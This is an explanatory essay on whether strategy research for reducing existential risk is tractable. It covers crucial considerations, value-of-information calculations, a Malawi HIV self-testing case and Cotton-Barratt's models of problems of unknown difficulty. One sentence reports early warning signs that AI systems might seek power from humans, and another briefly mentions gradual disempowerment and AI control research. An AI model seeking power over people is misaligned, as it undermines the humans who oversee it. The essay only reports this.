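# The tractability of strategy research: when strategic information is worth its cost and whether success can be predicted

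## What is strategy research, and why does it matter whether it is tractable?

Strategy research is high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, such as reducing the suffering of farm animals or lowering the risk that humanity destroys itself. The research is "high-level" because it deals with the overall plan and leaves the detail of carrying it out to others. The definition comes from a 2019 article that Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson wrote for Convergence, a new organisation that planned to do this kind of work. They were writing for the effective altruism movement, which tries to figure out how to do the most good and then do it. They focused mainly on reducing existential risks, which are events that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects.

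Strategy research can help only by improving decisions about where to put money and effort, and it can't do that unless the researchers reach an answer. Some questions may be too hard to make progress on at a reasonable cost, in which case a funder would do better to spend the money on the best plan already available. A question's tractability is how much progress one can expect from extra effort on it. Advocates of strategy research believe that enough of its questions are tractable to justify much more of it, though they admit that they can't predict which attempts will work.

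### Where it sits among other kinds of research

Rozendal and colleagues divide research into three levels by how close it is to action. The top level is values research, which is roughly ethics. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might conclude that the goal should be to minimise existential risk, while someone who cares mainly about humans and animals alive now might settle on minimising suffering on farms. Strategy research is the middle level, and it looks for the best plan to achieve a given goal. Their example is how to divide resources among existential risks, given how large each one is and how soon it might arrive. Tactics research is the lowest level, and it works out how to carry out one part of the plan. If the plan includes easing the competition to build human-level AI, a tactical question would be how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments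 on AI development.

Informing research and improvement research feed all three levels. Informing research studies what the world is like. For example, it estimates how probable each existential risk is, and a funder needs at least a rough idea of those probabilities to divide a budget sensibly among the risks. Improvement research works on research methods, for example on how far moral philosophers should rely on their intuitions.

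People who skip the strategic level still have a strategy, but they haven't examined it. The article's example is the rule "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that", which can do harm if the wrong people hear the wrong message. Facts are also hard to use without a plan. Someone who reads about a better method of gene writing won't know what to do about it if they have no view of how it affects the risks they care about.

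The borders between these classes are loose, and the scheme also applies to work that isn't about extinction. Rozendal and colleagues would call it strategy research when GiveWell, a charity evaluator, works out which types of programme to prioritise, and tactics research when it then assesses individual charities. They also prefer a broad definition of strategy research, which includes finding facts to settle a strategic question. A narrow definition would cover only making plans.

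That choice affects how tractable strategy research looks. Someone with no data on risk levels may well make no progress on how to split the budget, but has a chance if they are free to estimate the risks. Kristoffersson more or less conceded this on the EA Forum, where Rozendal and colleagues also posted the article. He didn't think strategy research could be useful without any tactics or data, but he thought a fairly small amount of data would be enough.

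### Crucial considerations and unknown signs

Macrostrategy is strategy research on humanity's long-term future. According to the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered it, and it was a core area of work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at Oxford. The institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page lists topics as varied as superintelligence, population ethics, game theory and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations).

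Much of macrostrategy is a search for crucial considerations. A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would radically change which high-level aims are worth pursuing. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of a hiker who uses a map and compass to fine-tune a heading and works out how much water to pour away to travel lighter. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and the careful reasoning about the heading is worthless.

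Several such considerations can turn up one after another and point in opposite directions, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could transform medicine and manufacturing, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. Somebody will develop it anyway, though, and it had better be responsible people, which favors funding again. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only shorten the time for preparation. Against that, nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, which is a reason to start one at once. Superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, while nanotechnology wouldn't remove the dangers of AI, so perhaps one should oppose the funding. But open opposition would alienate the scientists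 whose cooperation one needs. Bostrom ends the example there, though he sees no clear reason to think that there are no further considerations.

Anyone on that ladder faces strategic uncertainty, meaning they don't know which of the available actions help, which do nothing and which do harm. Rozendal and colleagues call the opposite strategic clarity. People who had it would know who the relevant actors are, what actions are open to them, how the future might develop from each action, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to rank those plans, and that they had missed nothing important. They judged that in 2019 the existential risk field had only a basic understanding of each of these.

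In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that outthink people, Bostrom argued that analysis has an especially high expected value in this situation. For many of the key parameters, he wrote, "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning whether more of the thing would be good or bad. If a funder knows that a programme helps, but not by how much, further study might change the size of the grant a little. If the funder doesn't know whether the programme helps or harms, study might lead the funder to refuse the grant, and anyone who makes the programme run more smoothly in the meantime may be increasing the harm it does.

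In the 2014 talk, Bostrom offered tentative guesses at some signs. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because faster machines would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and would let people build it with less understanding of it. He wanted faster progress on methods for controlling AI. He found the sign for economic growth very hard to tell. He even doubted whether a hypothetical secretary in Oxford's computer science department would do good by setting up a time-saving mailing list, since the main long-run effect might be to hasten AI very slightly. He advised settling signs like these early and postponing the question of leverage, meaning how much anyone can raise or lower the parameter.

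This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that research can find the signs. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 29*, which summarises the book's last chapter, gives two of Bostrom's tests for what to work on. The work should be good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and it should be elastic to effort, meaning that a given input yields a lot of output. Bostrom thought that strategic analysis passed both tests. Elasticity is close to what other writers call tractability, but uncertainty about signs isn't evidence of tractability and, if anything, is evidence against it. Bostrom reported that people who had thought hard about economic growth still made different guesses about its sign, and one explanation is that the question is very hard.

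### Two conditions and a concession

Rozendal and colleagues extended Bostrom's argument about AI to existential risk in general. They said that strategy research is worthwhile only if it significantly improves our understanding of which actions are valuable, insignificant or harmful, and people can get the information with a reasonable amount of effort.

There is decent evidence that better understanding would matter. The realisations that AI and synthetic biology might each be an existential risk greatly changed the priorities of people in the field. Plenty of open questions look as though they could do the same, such as how widely existential risk is spread over different causes, when an AI takeoff might happen, and how likely civilisation is to recover after a collapse. People disagree about all of these, and the answers would affect where money goes.

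The article says much less about whether anyone can get the answers for a reasonable amount of effort. It grants that strategy research would have no value if it were completely intractable, expresses a belief that some actors and some attempts can succeed, and adds that "it is hard to predict success beforehand", but goes no further. The article was also a case for founding Convergence, so its writers had an interest in the matter.

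Success is hard to predict in most research, but the paper raises a further problem when it lists the ways strategy research could do harm. It says that the value of a particular project is hard to assess even after it has finished, because its consequences are hard to trace back to it, and that a number of projects are very likely a waste of resources. This is worse than ordinary unpredictability, because a funder who never learns which projects worked has very little evidence for choosing better ones. A drug company can't tell in advance which compound will work either, but it finds out in the trial and can get better at choosing over the years.

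Rozendal and colleagues advise donors to accept failures for the sake of a few large successes, an approach called hits-based giving, and they expect the risk to fall as the field matures. This could be right, but only if the successes are large and common enough to outweigh the failures. The research must also reach someone who will act on it. Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge that there may already be enough usable strategic knowledge and too few people willing to use it, in which case lobbying would be a better use of the money than more research.

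Readers immediately questioned whether strategy research is tractable. One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum that also carried the article, asked why anyone should expect strategy research to be valuable when people have so little ability to predict events in most of the domains where existential risk arises. Convergence replied that better prediction is one purpose of strategy research. That is partly fair, but it assumes that the research works. On the EA Forum, a commenter named Max made a more precise objection. Max thought that many crucial considerations remain undiscovered but doubted that anyone could find them, believing that this type of research had already found almost all of those it could reliably identify. Max added that Convergence could refute this objection by delivering valuable results within the next few years.

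### Tractable, important and neglected

Someone can hold Max's view and still think that strategic questions matter enormously. We can't infer whether looking for an answer will help from how much good the answer would do (importance) or how few people are looking for it (neglectedness).

When a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, about dangerous AI, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation on Mars could one day kill people, and almost nobody is working on it, so it might score well on importance and very well on neglectedness. But Mars has no colony, and it's hard to think of anything a person could do today that would help. Ng thought the danger from AI was also so far off that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

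Ng's forecast that the danger from AI was perhaps hundreds of years away now looks poor. By April 2026, *Macrostrategy research*, Zershaaneh Qureshi's review for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, could cite examples of people using AI for sophisticated cyberattacks and early warning signs that AI systems might seek power from humans. Long before that, a participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group had seen the flaw in Ng's analogy. People would notice overpopulation on Mars, but technical work on AI safety might become tractable without anyone noticing, possibly after it is too late to do any good. So a verdict of "intractable" can be wrong or go out of date, and either error does harm.

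### Who does the work in 2026

The field is small. 80,000 Hours estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. The estimate excludes people who do a little of it alongside other work, as well as strategy research unrelated to AI, so the total for strategy research in the broad sense must be higher.

80,000 Hours considers Forethought the clearest example of an organisation that mainly does strategy research. Forethought is a nonprofit in Oxford that studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its *About us* page lists fourteen staff, nine of them in research posts. The group started in mid-2024. According to its launch announcement, it then had funding only until about March 2026, from two rich donors, and was looking for another one to two million dollars. It still runs on private donations.

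Most of the other organisations on 80,000 Hours' list do macrostrategy as part of something else:

- The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, such as *AI 2027*.
- ACS Research works on neglected issues such as gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses influence to AI bit by bit.
- Redwood Research mainly studies how to control and align AI systems, and has published some work on high-level strategy.
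- The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on "strategic readiness".
- Macroscopic Ventures combines research with grantmaking, on topics like the concentration of power.
- Rethink Priorities has a team on broader questions of prioritisation, and a new AI strategy team that had published nothing when the review came out.

The grantmakers Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving also have staff who do some of this work, as do the Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute. The Global Priorities Institute used to do it too, but it has shut down, like the Future of Humanity Institute.

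80,000 Hours counts the field's small size in its favour, since additional effort could go a long way. That follows if people have overlooked the field, but not if it is small because the questions are too hard for most people who try them. The same review warns that researchers often theorise about AI systems and political situations that don't exist yet, with little historical precedent and no easy way to check their conclusions. A reader of the 2019 article wondered what successful strategy research would look like from outside. Having noticed few standout successes, the reader inferred that either people weren't doing the research or it wasn't yielding results. The first explanation would be a reason to fund more of it, and the second a reason to fund less.

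## When is strategic information worth more than it costs?

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two programmes to choose between. Programme A is certain to produce 100 units of whatever good the funder cares about. Programme B has a 25% chance of producing 300 units and otherwise produces nothing. B averages 75 units, so a funder who has to decide today and wants the best average result should choose A.

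Now suppose someone can find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 25% chance that it would, in which case the funder switches to B and gets 300 units. Otherwise the funder stays with A and gets 100. The average is 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 100 = 150 units, 50 more than the funder could expect without the answer. Programme A produces one unit for every 100,000 dollars, so the answer is worth up to 5 million dollars.

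### The best choice after learning, minus the best choice now

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave this idea a general form. Write u(a, θ) for the value of taking action a when the true state of the world is θ. Write E for the average over all the states, weighted by how probable the decision-maker thinks each one is. Then:

value of perfect information = E[max u(a, θ)] − max E[u(a, θ)]

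Here "max" means choosing the best action. The decision-maker learns the state before choosing in the first term, but has to choose without knowing it in the second. A real study only shifts the probabilities, so Raiffa and Schlaifer averaged over its possible results, with the decision-maker choosing the best action after each one. They then subtracted the cost of the study to get its net gain. A result that doesn't change the choice adds no value.

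Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed the same idea in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He asked how much a company should pay a clairvoyant to answer a question it is uncertain about. No real study can give a better answer, so that amount is the most the company should spend on investigating the question.

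Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The work could cost anything from 0 to 1 unit of money, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. Without more information, the best bid is 1.25, which earns 27/96 on average. Learning the cost adds only 1/96, while learning the rival's bid adds 27/96, which doubles the average profit. The rival's bid has only twice the range of the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can bid just below it and win the contract. Learning both adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. So valuing the answer to each question in a strategy separately and adding up the values can give the wrong total.

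### Studies that can be wrong

Suppose the funder can get a study that gives the right verdict on B 80% of the time, whether or not B works. The study will favour B in 35% of cases. In 20% B works and the study is right, and in 15% B fails and the study is wrong. After a favourable verdict, B therefore has a 57% chance of working and is worth 171 units on average, so the funder switches to B. After an unfavourable verdict, B's chance falls to 8% and the funder stays with A. The overall average is 125 units, 25 more than without the study, so the study is worth 25 units, or 2.5 million dollars.

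A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here. A favourable result raises B's chance of success from 25% to 33%, which makes B worth exactly 100 units, the same as A. The funder therefore has no reason to change the grant, whatever the result. Above 60%, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 125,000 dollars. This threshold is awkward for strategy research, because on very hard questions people may only be able to do slightly better than guessing.

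The value of information also depends on how close the options were to begin with. If B had a 33% chance of success, the two programmes would look about equally good to the funder, and perfect information would be worth 67 units. If B had a 5% chance, perfect information would be worth 10.

We can use the same arithmetic to check Bostrom's argument that analysis is worth most when we don't even know whether a programme does good or harm. Suppose A's yield is somewhere between 80 and 120 units, with an average of 100. Learning the exact figure is worth nothing, because A beats B's average of 75 anyway. Suppose instead that A has a 75% chance of doing 200 units of good and a 25% chance of doing 200 units of harm. The average is still 100, but finding out is now worth about 69 units, because the funder can switch to B if A is harmful.

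So Bostrom's point holds for the programme the funder was going to support, but not for the alternative. If B does 100 units of harm whenever it fails, perfect information is still worth 50 units, because the funder wasn't going to choose B without it. The value of the 80% study falls from 25 units to 10, because a mistaken verdict in favour of B now leads to harm.

### Can free information make things worse?

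In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected value for an ideal decision-maker. Such a person has a precise probability for everything relevant, updates those probabilities correctly, and picks the action with the highest expected value. The evidence raises expected value unless the same action would be best after every possible result. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

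The proof comes down to one inequality. Let f(j, k) be the value of action j if the evidence turns out to be k, weighted by the probability of k. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, the decision-maker chooses an action separately for each result, and on the right, they choose one action for all of them. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to American taxes. If a government picks the best tax regime for each state separately, total income can't be lower than under a single national regime, because the government could give every state the same one.

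The theorem is about averages, so true information can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. In a 1967 follow-up, Howard calculated that learning its own cost leaves his bidding company worse off 7 times in 32. For instance, the company may learn that the work is cheap, lower its bid, and earn less on a contract it would have won anyway.

Good's conditions also exclude a lot of real research. Gathering the evidence must take no money or time and involve giving up no other opportunities. As Ahmed and Salow stress, it also mustn't affect anything that the success of the actions depends on. A published analysis of how a catastrophe could happen may fail that condition, because it could make the catastrophe more likely. The theorem can also fail for people whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers.

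Ahmed and Salow even describe a case in which you should refuse a free and harmless look. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a glance can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or a similar bet on even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you buy the bet on odd and lose. Without looking, you would have bought neither bet and lost nothing. The case relies on the disputed idea that people can fail to know exactly what their evidence is, so it's a weak reason to turn down free information in practice.

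### From the value of an answer to a budget

The 80% study is worth 2.5 million dollars if it produces an answer and the funder acts on it. Suppose the project has a 30% chance of reaching an answer, and the funder has a 50% chance of acting on that answer. The study is then worth 2.5 million × 0.3 × 0.5 = 375,000 dollars, which is the most it should cost before subtracting any cost of delay. These two discounts remove 85% of the study's value, whereas its errors removed only half the value of perfect information.

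In this example the study helps only when it favours B, since no other result changes the grant. The 50% figure should therefore be the chance that the funder will abandon its own plan when the evidence is against it. A funder that follows half of all the reports it commissions might hardly ever follow the unwelcome ones, and the study would then be worth far less than 375,000 dollars.

Delay could easily cancel out the study's remaining value. After the discounts, the study adds 3.75 units to a grant worth 100. If waiting for the result made both programmes 4% less valuable, the study wouldn't be worth doing even if it were free.

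These dollar figures assume that the money for the study comes from outside the 10 million and could otherwise do as much good per dollar as A. If it comes out of the grant and both programmes shrink proportionally, the ceiling falls only from 375,000 dollars to about 361,000. The figures also assume that the funder cares only about the average outcome. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that, for someone who cares about risk, analysts measure the value of information by either the rise in expected utility or the highest price that person should pay for it.

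The amount of money at stake matters much more than either of these refinements. If the same answer guided $1 billion instead of $10 million, the ceiling would be $37.5 million. This is the best argument for strategy research, but it holds only if the people who control the money would act on the answer.

### HIV self-testing in Malawi

Health economists have made calculations like these with real data. *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health* (Woods, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for funders such as the Gates Foundation and Britain's Medical Research Council. The funder first names the decision a study could influence and the people whose health depends on that decision. It then estimates how much a better decision would improve their health, and compares that gain with the health the research money could buy elsewhere.

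Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, applied the method to a proposed HIV self-testing programme in Malawi. They measured benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. From a 50-year model, they estimated that the programme would avert about 1.88 million DALYs and cost $888 million. They assumed that other HIV services avert one DALY for every $500, so the same money spent there would avert about 1.78 million. The programme's net gain was therefore about 108,000 DALYs, which is small for a programme of its size.

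The programme would do worse than the alternatives if it led to a diagnosis for fewer than 5% of the people it targeted, or if it cost more than $9.98 per eligible person. Woods and colleagues put the chance of each at about one in three. They then estimated the value of a three-year study of the outcomes and a one-year study of the costs. The table shows how many DALYs each study would avert by improving the decision.

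| | Outcomes study (3 years) | Cost study (1 year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the time the study takes | 41,740 | 89,375 |
| Programme runs during the study | 12,376 | 66,380 |
| Programme waits for the study | −19,869 | 66,996 |

At 500 dollars per DALY, the top row would justify spending up to 20.9 million dollars on the outcomes study and 44.7 million on the cost study. But if Malawi delayed the programme until the outcomes study was finished, people would be worse off than without the study, because three years without self-testing would lose more health than the better decision would gain. The cost study is quick, so it is worth roughly the same whether or not Malawi waits for it.

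These figures are upper limits because they assume that each study removes all doubt about what it measures. They also depend heavily on the price of 500 dollars per DALY. One estimate for general health spending in Malawi is 138 dollars per DALY. If that is the right price, self-testing isn't worth funding even on optimistic assumptions, so both studies are worth nothing, including the cost study, which had an upper limit of 44.7 million dollars at the higher price.

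The Malawi case was a demonstration, and no funder based a decision on it. Woods and colleagues say that research funders don't routinely use this kind of evidence, and that institutions would have to change before funders would.

Strategy researchers have a harder job, because they usually have no earlier trials, no tested model and no agreed price for a unit of good. For cases where data are missing, Woods and colleagues suggest working out what one would have to assume for the research to be worth funding, then asking whether those assumptions are plausible. Strategy researchers can do the same. In the funder example, someone who doubts that the study could be right more than 60% of the time can reject it without estimating anything else.

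### Do organisations measure the wrong things?

*The Value of Information in War* credits the consultant Douglas Hubbard with helping to popularise Howard's theory. Hubbard claims that organisations tend to measure the variables with the least information value. If that is true of strategy research, a lot of careful work is going into questions whose answers wouldn't change any decision.

The bidding company in Howard's example could make this mistake by sending its accountants to study its own costs, since it has the records. It would learn almost nothing useful, while knowing the rival's bid would be worth 27 times as much. But the example is invented, with convenient numbers, and doesn't show how common the mistake is.

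Hubbard's evidence for the general claim is his experience with consulting clients. They aren't a random sample of organisations, and he is judging their habits with a method that he sells. Also, once a client has measured something well, little uncertainty about it remains, so measuring it further will have a low value even if the original measurement was well worth making. Showing that the effort was misdirected would require calculating the information values before the client started measuring.

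Adam Finkel, a former senior US government official, offers some independent support in his commentary on Martin (2012), *Understanding the Value of Business Information*. Finkel spent about 25 years trying to interest regulators, especially the Environmental Protection Agency, in these methods, with little success. He saw research managers ask their colleagues which problems mattered most and then direct research to those problems. Finkel thinks this is better than not asking, but the size of a problem is a poor guide to the value of studying it, because a big problem with one clearly best solution doesn't need much more research.

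Finkel illustrates this with a pollutant that kills an unknown number of people each year. A regulator can do nothing, spend 10 million dollars a year to prevent 80% of the deaths, or spend 20 million to prevent 96%. If a life is worth a million dollars (Finkel's figure, which he calls appallingly low), the 10-million option is best when the pollutant would kill between 12.5 and 62.5 people a year. On his assumptions, which include a very wide range of possible death tolls, knowing the exact toll is worth about 8 million dollars a year. But once the regulator is sure the toll lies between 12.5 and 62.5, a more precise figure is worth nothing because it wouldn't change the decision.

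Finkel thinks agencies resist partly because a method that can expose some research as superfluous is a mixed blessing for the people who run it, and partly because senior officials often trust their own judgment over any formal procedure. He considers the most basic obstacle the habit of analysing a problem exhaustively before considering solutions. Until there are options to compare, nobody can tell which facts would help to choose between them.

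Finkel describes what he saw, mostly at one agency, and doesn't count how often research money went to the wrong variable. I would treat Hubbard's claim only as a good reason to check one's own research agenda.

Rozendal and colleagues advise people to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". Sensitivity to new information is the right test, but under the theory a question isn't worth more just because it is high-level. A lower-level question is worth more than a high-level one if only the lower-level answer would change how money is spent.

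### Subtracting the harms

The discussion so far has covered only the money and delay that strategy research involves. Rozendal and colleagues say it can do harm by wasting resources, creating strategic confusion and spreading hazardous information.

The cost of a study already includes what the money could have done elsewhere, so we don't need to subtract waste separately. The exception is when good researchers are scarce and their salaries understate the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

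The calculations only partly account for confusion. The 25 units for the 80% study already allow for wrong verdicts, but only if the funder knows how often they occur. If the funder believes the study is right 80% of the time when it is no better than a coin toss, then half the time the funder gives up A for B with no good reason, and the average loss is 12.5 units, or $1.25 million. Overrated research can therefore be worse than none, even if it's free.

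The confusion can also harm other people. Rozendal and colleagues point out that bad research makes good research harder to find. They also worry that researchers could exaggerate how uncertain everything is, causing careful people to hold back while careless ones take the lead.

The value of strategic information is hardest to estimate when the information is hazardous. Someone who maps the ways civilisation could end may discover a new one, and publishing it could inspire a malicious or careless reader. Publishing a plan can also help opponents block it. The benefit of the funder's study depends on the funder acting on it, but the harm can come from anyone who reads it. After the discounts, the study was worth 3.75 units, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 3,750 units of harm would cancel that. The risk is surely far smaller for most questions about how to divide a budget, but it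 might not be for research on new routes to catastrophe.

One commenter on LessWrong thought that public strategy work probably does more harm than good, since good work runs into hazardous information and bad work creates confusion. Rozendal replied that this was a very strong claim and named two published pieces that he considered good and beneficial, one on the "unilateralist's curse". The commenter answered that private discussion can produce good public results, and that those pieces weren't examples of a public research process. This left a much narrower disagreement about who should see the drafts. Rozendal argued that more readers bring better feedback and that outsiders can learn enough to contribute. Keeping work private lowers the risk from hazardous information, but it also removes critics who might have caught a mistake and leaves fewer people able to act on the answer.

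### Is research safer than action?

Rozendal and colleagues claim that strategy research is less likely than action to cause harm directly. They argue that its recommendations are less likely to be wrong because they are general and imprecise. The recommendations are also further from being carried out, which leaves more chances to correct mistakes, and researchers can change course in response to what they find. By contrast, someone who approaches the wrong policymakers about existential risk may make a government less willing to take the subject seriously. The article supports this claim with reasoning but no data, and lists the question among those that need further study.

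The argument that strategy research is too imprecise to do much damage is weaker than it seems. Vague advice is rarely false, but it also rarely gives a funder a reason to switch from A to B, and advice that never changes a choice has no value. If strategy research is specific enough to redirect large sums, as its advocates expect, it can also do a lot of damage when it is wrong.

Strategy research is further from action, which leaves time to catch mistakes, but only if somebody checks the work. Its mistakes can also spread further. Rozendal and colleagues say that answers to less direct questions are more widely relevant, and the same must be true of wrong answers. A clumsy meeting might spoil relations with one ministry, whereas a mistaken view about which risk is largest could misdirect every grant that depends on it. Hazardous information can also do harm before anyone carries out a plan,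 and its publisher can't take it back.

Strategy research is useless unless someone eventually acts, so the choice is between acting now and acting later with better information. Acting now can also produce information. Rozendal and colleagues accept that it's hard to learn how receptive policymakers are without talking to them. In the Malawi case, the outcomes study was worth doing only if the programme ran at the same time.

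Malawi could have scaled the programme back if the results were bad, losing little more than the set-up costs. The case for doing the research first is much stronger for an initial approach to a government about human extinction, because that is harder to take back.

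## How do returns change when nobody knows how hard the question is?

The funder's study was worth 375,000 dollars assuming it had a 30% chance of reaching an answer. For a real strategic question, that chance is often the hardest number to estimate. For example, nobody knows if it would take three more years of work or three hundred to determine whether economic growth is good or bad overall.

Owen Cotton-Barratt addressed this question in a 2014 series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, beginning with *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He focused on one-off problems, which people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with others of similar difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well because it mostly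 means repeating a known task. Splitting a one-off problem into parts may not help much, since one part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

### A threshold somewhere between x and y

Cotton-Barratt's model starts with a fixed difficulty, D, for each problem. Spending achieves nothing until it reaches D, which is enough to solve the whole problem.

Nobody knows D, so the next step is to spread the probability over a range. Let x be the smallest effort that could plausibly be enough and y the largest. The model spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so D is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 researcher-years as between 10 and 100. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior, a "prior" being what someone believes before the work starts. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then:

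chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose a question could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance of an answer by 10 researcher-years, 50% by 100 and 75% by 1,000. Every doubling of total effort adds the same 7.5 percentage points, but each doubling takes twice as much added work as the one before.

Cotton-Barratt meant the model for cases where we don't know even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, he suggested that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing it. The model treats our beliefs about D as a flat box, level between two limits and zero outside them. He thought real beliefs would look more like a smooth hump, but in his illustration the box was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

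The third step is to learn from failure. If z units of effort have produced no answer, D must be greater than z, so we delete the part of the box below z and scale up the rest. The chance of success from one more unit becomes:

chance from the next unit = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. In the example, after 100 researcher-years of failure, the next researcher-year has about a 0.22% chance of success. That is twice the original box's figure for that year, because failure has ruled out half the possibilities.

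The chance per year falls until total effort reaches about 37% of the upper limit y, then rises, because the model assumes that the answer must arrive before y. In the example, the chance is about 0.03% at 3,700 researcher-years and 0.11% at 9,000. If a team had guessed the limit of 10,000, the guess alone would cause this rise in its estimated chance.

Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem has no reason to prefer one unit for measuring effort over another. Cotton-Barratt showed that this leads to a Pareto distribution for the total effort needed. If the problem is still unsolved after z units of effort, the chance that the next unit solves it is α/z, where α sets how quickly the probability of remaining unsolved falls as effort grows. With α at 0.3, there is about a 50% chance that the answer will take more than ten times the effort so far, however large that effort already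 is.

Choosing α is hard. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems, but those are the ones that turned out to be soluble, so the estimate would probably be too optimistic. The Pareto version also assumes that every problem has a solution. He thought most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value of α. In both versions, the result depends mostly on z, which is in the denominator.

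Some problems don't fit either version. A job may include 1,000 units of routine work that nobody can skip, so it can't be finished with less. Or a slow method may be sure to work at 100,000 units, and the only doubt is whether a faster one exists. A strategic question can have both features. Comparing two programmes to help farm animals might require reading hundreds of studies before anyone could say anything useful, while a long trial of both would probably settle the question eventually.

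### What is another unit of effort worth?

In a second post, Cotton-Barratt worked out the value of extra effort. Let z be the effort so far and p the chance of an answer by the time total effort reaches y. If p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between z and y, the chance of success from the next unit is p / (z × ln(y/z)). Multiplying by the benefit, B, gives:

value of the next unit = B × k/z, where k = p / ln(y/z)

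He took B to be the benefit of having the solution one year earlier. If a problem is soluble, somebody will probably solve it eventually, so extra work now mainly brings the solution forward. A funder who could invest the money at interest rate i should therefore keep spending until total spending, z, reaches kB/i. If k is 1/15 and i is 3%, that is about twice B.

This is wrong for an answer that is useful only once. Cotton-Barratt's example is breaking a cipher to read a single message, where B should be the whole value of reading it. Much strategy research is like that. If a funder has to divide a budget by June, an answer in July can't inform that decision, though it might help with the next one.

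The formula closely matches a method that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were already using informally, which rates causes by scale (B), neglectedness (1/z) and tractability (k). Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the method, and he thought the match was some evidence in its favour. He also thought the formula added a new point, that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. The guess about how much more work a problem needs appears only inside a logarithm, so even a very bad guess has a limited effect on the result.

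His illustration was nuclear fusion. When many people are funding a problem and their spending grows steadily, the formula simplifies to pB / (R × ln(y/z)), where R is current spending per year. The follow-up post *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* gives his inputs. A quick search had turned up $1.5 billion a year of spending, which he raised to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. He guessed that working fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world economy. And he assumed a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as it had so far:

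(0.5 × 1,000 billion) / (5 billion × 4.6) ≈ 22 dollars of benefit per dollar spent

If success took 10,000 times the past effort instead of 100 times, the estimate would only halve, to about $11. If the yearly benefit were a tenth of his guess, the estimate would fall to about $2. These were rough inputs from 2014, and he concluded only that fusion deserved a more careful calculation.

Cotton-Barratt's estimates of the cost-effectiveness of anti-ageing research varied widely. He assumed spending of $1 billion a year, a benefit of 250 million years of healthy life annually, and a 20% chance of success by the time total effort reached 300 times the past effort. This gave a cost of about $114 per year of healthy life. His previous estimate, for a conference talk, had been a couple of orders of magnitude better, and he supposed he "must have been in a more optimistic mood". The logarithm reduces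 the effect of a bad guess about the effort required, but not of bad guesses about the spending, the benefit or the chance of success.

### Ten researcher-years on a strategic question

Suppose people have spent ten researcher-years on a strategic question without answering it, and a funder thinks there is a 40% chance of an answer by 1,000. Then k is 0.4/ln(100), or 0.087, and the next researcher-year has about a 0.87% chance of success. (This is the rate at the start of the year. Over the whole year it comes to 0.83%.)

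Now suppose 100 researcher-years of work have not produced an answer. Out of 100 such questions, we would have expected 20 to be answered by now, 20 more to be answered between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, and 60 to remain unanswered after that. Of the 80 still unanswered, we expect 20 to be answered by 1,000 researcher-years, so the chance of success by then has fallen from 40% to 25%. The chance that the next researcher-year produces the answer has fallen much further, to about 0.11%.

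The last column of the table shows the minimum an answer would have to be worth for the next year of work to pay for itself, assuming a researcher-year costs 150,000 dollars.

| Researcher-years without an answer | Chance of an answer by 1,000 | Chance from the next year | Answer must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.87% | $17 million |
| 30 | 34% | 0.32% | $47 million |
| 100 | 25% | 0.11% | $138 million |
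| 300 | 15% | 0.04% | $365 million |
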